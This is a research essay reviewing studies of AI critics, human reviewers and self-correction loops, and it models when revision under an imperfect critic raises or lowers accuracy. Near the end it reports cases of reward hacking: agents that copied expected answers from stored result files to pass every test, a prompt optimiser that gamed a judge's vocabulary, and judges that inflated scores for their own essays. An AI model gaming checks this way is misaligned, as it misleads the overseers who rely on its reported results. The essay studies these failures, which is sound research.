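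GPT-5.4 may also have been the better reviewer, regardless of how much it differed from Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a more capable one. Claude did better on code and GPT-5.4 did better on the tutorials, so the best pairing may depend on the kind of work.

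The records are also incomplete. Song, the sole author, had no raw output for Claude's reviews and excluded one set of its self-reviews because the findings might not have been unedited model output. Nobody checked by hand whether the program matched reviews to errors correctly. The program compared keywords with Korean descriptions, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English. It may therefore have undercounted the errors Claude found.

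Another limitation is that the experiment used planted errors, which Wu and colleagues found models can spot far more easily than real ones. The experiment shows how much two reviewers' findings overlap, but not whether a reviewer misses the errors that the generator tends to make.

### AI reviews that repeat each other

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms from peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The journals' own reviewers wrote some of the reviews, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the others. Pairs of AI reviews shared 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviews, even though the three models came from different companies.

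The AI reviews were limited to five criticisms each, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. With only five choices, the models may all have picked the most obvious problems, which would raise the overlap. Still, about a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing that any human reviewer had raised. An AI review and a human review together therefore cover more than either does alone, while a third AI review may add little.

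Reviews that conferences and journals received show a similar pattern. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used a model to extract the criticisms from each review and match them across reviews of the same paper. At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, the average overlap between two reviews of a paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. A third review added 6.12 problems to those in the first two for 2026 and 5.46 for 2027.

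Gusev then ran a detector of AI-generated text on the reviews. Two reviews flagged as AI-written overlapped more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper, by 3.0 points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points in 2026–2027. Across five journal sources, the gap was 5.4 points. Having a model rewrite human reviews raised their overlap by less than one point, which suggests that the gap is not mainly due to similar wording making reviews easier to match.

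The detector also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished, so a human may have found the problems in a flagged review. Overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5% at ICLR, though it is unclear how much of this came from AI use that the detector missed. Overlap isn't always bad, since two careful reviewers should both notice a fatal flaw. The drop in the number of new problems that a third review finds is more worrying for anyone who counts on extra reviewers to find what the others missed.

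Training critics on other critics' output may make this worse. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), models trained on machine-written reviews gave a narrower range of ratings and wrote reviews that were more alike. The experiment covered only one family of models and two rounds of training, and more varied reviews are not necessarily better. But it suggests that replacing human critiques can reduce the variety of reviews, which a test of a single critic's accuracy would not detect.

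### Are people's errors independent of models' errors?

If people missed the same errors as models, keeping them would add little beyond what another model could offer. Several studies have compared the two on the same items:

| Task | Correlation between two models' errors | Correlation between people's and models' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements relevant to AI safety | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Spotting AI-generated images | 0.66–0.84 | 0.26–0.34 |
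| Rating research pitches in management | – | about 0.03 |

The top row comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was being deceptive. Three people voted on each item. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. People and the model therefore tended to make errors on the same items, though less so than two models did.

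The image results, from *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), show a wider gap between people and models. The figure for research pitches is calculated from counts in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026). On 20 of 89 pitches, senior experts and models trained for the task were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced about 19 such cases. This is the best evidence for independence, but the sample is small and the experts' majority verdict was right on only 37 pitches.

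People and models share some weaknesses. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both found it hardest to notice when an argument left out a premise. Models detected 30% to 68% of these omissions, but 70% to 94% of contradictions. A human reviewer is therefore more likely to help when a draft contains a false statement than when it leaves out a necessary one.

People also judge less independently when they see a model's suggestions first. Without help, Shi and colleagues' raters were right on 36.7% of the items that Claude Sonnet got wrong. When they saw three possible answers from the model, each with a short reason, this fell to 20.6%, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. With another form of help, from Gemini, overall accuracy rose by two percentage points, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would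 miss that people had become worse at correcting the model.

Even when people's judgements remain independent, someone has to know when to trust them. Choosing perfectly between the human and Claude answers would have given the right answer 78.0% of the time. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets and methods for choosing, which on average did 0.3 points worse than always using the better source. Critiques may be easier to combine than bare answers, because a reader can check them.

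These studies mostly compare answers or verdicts, and their human participants were often not experts. To find out whether people catch what critics miss, researchers would need drafts with a generator's own errors, not planted ones. An automated critic would review each draft first. Another run of the same critic, a critic from another company, and an expert who had not seen any of the critiques would also review it, and the researchers would record which of them found each error the first review missed. Suppose experts found 40% of the missed errors. If the other company's critic found 35%, experts would add little for their price, but if it found only 10%, it would be a poor substitute for them.

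The hardest part of testing this would be making a complete list of errors, since any that every reviewer misses would otherwise be left out of the results. Using programs with thorough tests, or proofs that a computer can check, would avoid much of this problem. For letters, policy advice and other work without such checks, researchers could use older drafts whose faults have since become known. Olausson and colleagues came close to the right design with 40 failing programs, because both people and GPT-4 commented on errors that GPT-4 had actually made. But the average repair rates don't show whether people's comments helped fix the same programs as GPT-4's comments or the ones that GPT-4's comments had failed to fix.

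## When does revision under an imperfect critic help or harm?

When a critic misses an error, the draft stays as bad as it was. A false alarm can do more damage, because the generator may change something that was right. Whether revision raises or lowers accuracy depends on how often each happens and on what the generator does with the critique.

### The condition for one round

Suppose every draft is either correct or wrong, and the generator revises only the drafts that the critic flags. Let a be the share of drafts that are correct. The critic flags a share d of the wrong drafts (the detection rate), and the generator repairs a share s of those. The critic also flags a share f of the correct drafts (the false-alarm rate), and the generator breaks a share b of those. One round then changes accuracy by

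(1 − a)ds − afb,

so it helps only if (1 − a)ds is greater than afb.

Suppose 80 of 100 drafts are correct. If the critic detects 80% of the wrong ones, it flags 16, and a generator that repairs half of them fixes 8. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the critic also flags 8 correct drafts. If the generator breaks half of those, accuracy still rises from 80% to 84%. With a false-alarm rate of 25%, the generator breaks 10 correct drafts and accuracy falls to 78%, even though the critic still detects 80% of the wrong ones.

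The highest false-alarm rate at which revision still helps is (1 − a)ds / (ab). With the same values of d, s and b, it falls quickly as first drafts improve:

| First drafts that are correct (%) | Revision helps if the false-alarm rate is below (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80 |
| 80 | 20 |
| 90 | 8.9 |
| 95 | 4.2 |
| 99 | 0.8 |

A better generator produces fewer wrong drafts for revision to repair and more correct drafts for it to break. Revision helps if the share of the critic's flags that are justified exceeds b / (s + b), which is one half in this example. At 95% accuracy, a critic with a 10% false-alarm rate flags 4 wrong drafts and 9.5 correct ones in every 100, so only about 30% of its flags are justified. Upgrading the generator while keeping the old critic can therefore make revision harmful where it used to help.

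A better generator's remaining errors may also be harder to repair, which would lower s. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, looked for this effect in three older models on school mathematics. The most accurate, DeepSeek-Chat, repaired 5 of its 30 errors (17%) when asked to check its work, and GPT-3.5 repaired 45 of 168 (27%). DeepSeek-Chat made so few errors that the difference could easily be due to chance.

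Li's results also show a limit of the formula. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong, yet it repaired 29% of them when told to verify and correct its solution. It must have solved some problems afresh without identifying the mistake. When a generator may revise any draft, flagged or not, it is simpler to count how many wrong drafts become right and how many right ones become wrong. Li tested only wrong answers, so the study doesn't measure how often revision makes a right answer wrong.

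### Self-correction before reasoning models

In 2023, several groups reported that models could correct their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains depended on gold answers. The loops stopped as soon as a draft matched the gold answer, so the model never had a chance to break a correct one. In the terms of the condition, f was zero. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds with this stopping rule, then let the models decide for themselves whether to change their answers:

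| Model and test | First answer (%) | Gold answer decides when to stop (%) | Model decides (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test, so a model that learns its answer is wrong can rule out one option. That helps explain the large gain in the second row. Wrong options on this test often look relevant to the question, so a model asked to look for problems may switch from the right option to a wrong one. That would explain the collapse in the same row.

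The wording of the prompt matters too. Llama 2 initially answered 62.0% of GSM8K problems correctly. One round of self-correction lowered this to 43.5% when the prompt asked the model to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it asked the model to verify the answer and explain.

Huang and colleagues also found a case where revision improved the output because the first prompt was weak. The task was to write a text containing a given list of words, and the feedback prompt stated the requirements more clearly than the first prompt did. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, first drafts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

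Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and similarly found no study that reliably showed a model improving its answers on general tasks just by being prompted for feedback on them. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as producing a list of names that a model can check one at a time. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training for the purpose. Kamoi and colleagues identified writing the feedback, rather than revising the answer, as the bottleneck.

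### Reasoning models since 2025

Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and often correct themselves along the way. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into models' working and found that a range of open-weight models, including some without special training for long reasoning, often corrected them before finishing the answer. Models tend to spot planted errors more easily than their own. But if a model has already caught its easier mistakes by the time it submits a draft, a separate round of revision has less to repair.

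Recent results for self-correction are better than those of 2023, though they depend heavily on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, counted the changes in both directions when models revised their own answers. The last two columns are percentages of all answers:

| Task | Model | First answers correct (%) | Wrong to right (%) | Right to wrong (%) |
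|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (SAT) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 22.6 | 0.4 |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0 | 15.5 | 9.8 |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

In the logic puzzles, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long formula. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, and all five models in the study rarely changed a correct solution to an incorrect one. On the hard reasoning benchmark, self-correction also tended to help more on subtasks whose answers were easier to check.

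In the last row of the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained a little accuracy from revision only because about two-thirds of its first answers were wrong. It fixed 16% of its wrong answers but changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. At the same rates, it would have lost accuracy on any test where more than 37% of its first answers were right.

The study did not compare self-correction with majority voting or fresh attempts, so some of the gains may come simply from trying again. Models can also revise by default. In Codenames, a game in which players give one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

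Longer written work gives models more trouble. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. Each problem came with a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if a judge model found that it met them all. In one condition the models revised without help for up to five turns, and in another they learned after each turn which requirements they had missed:

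| Model | First answer passes (%) | Fifth turn, no help (%) | Fifth turn, told what was missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |

Most of these models could make the needed changes but did not identify them on their own. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist without saying which requirements it had missed. Its score after five turns rose to 75.8%, so it could find many of its own failures once it had the full list of requirements. When models received only half of the relevant feedback, they addressed that half and made little progress on the rest.

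The guided scores overstate what an ordinary critique would achieve. The researchers wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item can reveal part of the solution, and the feedback named the exact points on which the judge would mark the revision. The models also date from 2025. Their successors probably write better first drafts, but they won't necessarily gain more from revising, because a better draft has fewer flaws to fix and more good material that a revision could damage.

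### What further rounds do

If the critic examined every draft afresh in each round and the four rates stayed the same, accuracy would move towards

ds / (ds + fb).

In the example with a 10% false-alarm rate, accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, then 86.2%, and levels off at about 89%. With a 25% rate, it falls towards 76%. The starting accuracy does not appear in the formula, so a long enough loop would end at the same level whether the first drafts were good or bad, and a strong generator paired with a careless critic would gradually lose its advantage.

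In practice, the rates change from round to round. The generator fixes the easier errors first, and errors that both it and the critic miss remain after every round. Later rounds are therefore likely to help less, or harm more, than the first.

Many loops try to prevent harm by keeping a revision only if it scores higher than the previous draft. This works if the score is accurate, but models tend to overrate their own work. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured this self-bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own output and the true score. They tested six models on translation, constrained writing and mathematics, and the bias generally grew over up to ten rounds of revision.

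In one case, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice as a statement about "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". On a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect, the human scores for this translation and its next two revisions were −11, −12 and −11. GPT-4's own scores were −11, −10 and 0, although the second revision still described four rats.

The bias grows partly because the loop keeps a new draft that scores higher, whether the draft is better or the model overrates it more. A graduate student who rated 50 translations by each of three models, before and after ten rounds of revision, found no measurable improvement. Over those rounds, GPT-4's average overrating grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points. Accurate feedback from outside the model reduced the bias.

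Scores can also rise while quality falls. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Three people with a background in the humanities then rated each version by the same criteria. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell by the last round. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and the human raters also scored its later essays higher.

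The inflation in the judge's scores depended on its context. A second copy of GPT-3.5 that was given each essay without the earlier conversation produced scores close to the human ones. When the author and judge were given different numbers of earlier drafts, the judge's scores no longer differed statistically significantly from the human scores. Scoring the final draft in a fresh session is therefore a simple precaution.

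More recent cases involve systems that revise their standing instructions instead of a single answer. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a loop that rewrote the prompt of a defect-finding system. After one change, a judge model accepted 80.0% of the system's explanations, up from 23.1%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. A bad instruction in a shared prompt affects every later answer until somebody removes it, whereas a misleading critique in an ordinary loop may spoil only one.

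Improving the judge on a small sample may not solve this. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels in 80% of cases. On the full set of 54 repositories, it agreed with the human labels in only 51.9% of cases.

### Damage outside the critique

The condition treats a draft as simply right or wrong, but a long report can improve in one place and get worse in another. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. A model playing the user asked for revisions. Some requests named a requirement from an expert's checklist that a judge model found the report had missed, so the criticism was sound unless the judge was mistaken.

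The agents satisfied at least 90% of these requests, but they also damaged material they had not been asked to change. OpenAI's agent added the missing content in 93.6% of cases. In the same revisions, 29.7% of the requirements its report had already covered scored lower. At these rates, a report that covers 12 of 20 requirements would gain about one from a request and lose some or all of the credit for three or four others. Many of these losses were partial and the agents sometimes improved other parts, so the overall scores fell by less than this suggests. Some of the losses may also be noise in the judge model's scoring.

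More detailed prompts and a separate agent for revision did not solve the problem, and the agents kept undoing earlier edits over as many as four rounds of revision. A program could limit the damage by allowing changes only to the passages the critique mentions. But this rule would be too strict when the critique is about a report's structure, because fixing the structure may require changes throughout.

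### Bad critiques and poor uptake

When a revision fails, the critique may have been wrong or the generator may have failed to use it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tried to rule out the first explanation. Their critic, GPT-4.1 mini, saw the gold answer and, where available, the full solution. It explained what was wrong without revealing the answer, and the generator had up to ten attempts. Every generator fell short of the accuracy it could have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME, a set of competition math problems, even the best generators were 15% to 25% below that level.

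The researchers attribute most of the remaining errors to generators that did not act on clear and accurate feedback. This may overstate the generators' share of the errors, because a critic that knows the answer can still misplace the mistake. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), models looked for the first wrong step in 107 flawed solutions. When they also received the right answer, the share of solutions in which they named no wrong step fell from 38% to 17%, but the share in which they pointed to a step after the first mistake rose from 21% to 35%. A generator that receives such a critique may rewrite the later step and leave the first mistake in place. So gold answers can raise d considerably without raising s as much.

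The exact-feedback experiments by Jiang, Liu and colleagues avoid this difficulty, because a program wrote the feedback. The weaker models still failed often, but the two best, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, succeeded in at least 99% of cases. So uptake hardly limits the best current models when the feedback is exact and the requirements are easy to count.

Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task, contained a draft identical to an earlier one. Deleting the earlier drafts and feedback while keeping the current ones raised Llama 3.1 8B's chance of escaping the repetition by 42 percentage points, but raised its final success rate by only 11 points, to 21.7%. Since clearing the history rarely made a failing run succeed, a revision loop could check for repeated drafts and hand the task to another model when one appears.

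A critique can help or harm depending on how much detail it contains, even when the judgement behind it is the same. In *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026), seven models translated sentences from parliamentary records in six language directions, then revised their translations after a critique. Another model rewrote each critique in a short and a detailed version, both with the same score, main issue and recommendation. For a German sentence about heart disease, the short version listed two mistranslated phrases and recommended a revision. The detailed version also covered what the translation got right and discussed each phrase at length.

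Short critiques led to better translations than detailed ones in all 42 combinations of model and language direction. Revised translations averaged 83.3 on an automatic quality scale with short critiques and 80.7 with detailed ones. But the original translations, measured on a larger set, averaged 83.5, so the short critiques mostly avoided making the translations worse. On another subset, asking for a second version without any critique improved the translations by 0.4 points.

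Revising with the critics' original comments lowered the score of the strongest translator, Gemma3-27B, from 85.6 to 83.4, but raised that of the weaker Qwen2.5-7B from 81.7 to 82.5. This fits the condition, since a strong translator's first draft contains more correct text that revision can damage. However, the weakest translator, Mistral-7B, also got worse, so the quality of the first draft doesn't fully explain the results. The models were fairly small, and nearly all the scores came from automatic metrics rather than people.

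A generator that acts on more of the critiques it receives will usually repair more errors but also break more correct drafts, so both s and b rise. If most of the critic's flags are false alarms, acting on more of them makes revision worse. REFINER's noise experiment showed this when a generator trained on perfect feedback also followed wrong feedback. It would help more if the generator checked each criticism before acting on it, or if a second model did so, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does for analyses of proofs.

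### What tools add and what they leave unchecked

Supporters of refinement loops can reply that much of this evidence concerns feedback a model produces from its own knowledge. Running a test, searching the web or checking a proof supplies information the generator lacks. A good test suite keeps f close to zero for whatever it covers, because a program that passes gets no complaint. It also limits the damage from a bad revision, since the loop can rerun the tests and restore the old program if the new one fails. In the CTRL experiments, self-critique broke no working programs when the model could see the test results.

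The generator may still misread an accurate error message, as Tayal and colleagues point out. A web search can return a page that is wrong or miss the relevant one. The delay and cost of running the tools also add up over many rounds.

A more serious limit is that a tool checks only what somebody has specified. Tests could easily have missed the "/safedir" security hole that CriticGPT found. If they had covered only one file inside the folder and one in an unrelated folder, the program would have passed and the revision loop would have stopped. A proof checker can confirm that a formal proof is valid but can't check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. A program can compare the dose in a letter to a patient with the medical record, but it can't determine whether the patient will understand the instructions.

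A generator that must pass a check may also find a way to pass without doing the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents that found stored result files and copied the expected answer word for word. They scored 100% on all six test suites, where runs without this exploit had scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. Developers can prevent this exploit by keeping the answers where agents can't access them, and can guard against subtler ones with a second set of tests that the revision loop never uses.

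### Separating the critic's fault from the generator's

The exact-feedback experiments kept the feedback correct and varied the generator, while the translation study kept the judgement fixed and varied its form. To divide the blame for a failed revision, researchers would need to vary critic and generator on the same drafts. They could collect 1,000 drafts from one model, half correct and half containing its own errors, on tasks with a trusted way to judge the result. Several generators would then revise each draft under these conditions:

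1. A request to revise, with no critique.
2. A critique written for a different draft.
3. The automated critic's critique.
4. The same critique after experts have removed false claims, corrected mistakes and added errors that the critic missed.

The critiques should be similar in length and layout, since the translation study found that detail alone can change the outcome. Another group of experts should check the corrected critiques without knowing how the revisions turned out, so that nobody blames a generator for ignoring wrong advice.

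Suppose a generator repairs 10% of the wrong drafts with no critique, 30% with the automated critique and 50% with a corrected version of that critique. The critic's mistakes then account for 20 points of the failures. The remaining 50 points could be due to the generator failing to use the critique or to problems that are too hard for any of the models. If another generator repairs 80% with the same corrected critiques, at least 30 of those 50 points are due to the first generator. On correct drafts, the corrected critique would say that nothing needs to change. If the generator still breaks a draft after that critique, the critic's mistakes are not the cause. If it breaks the draft only after the automated critique, a false alarm is the likely cause.
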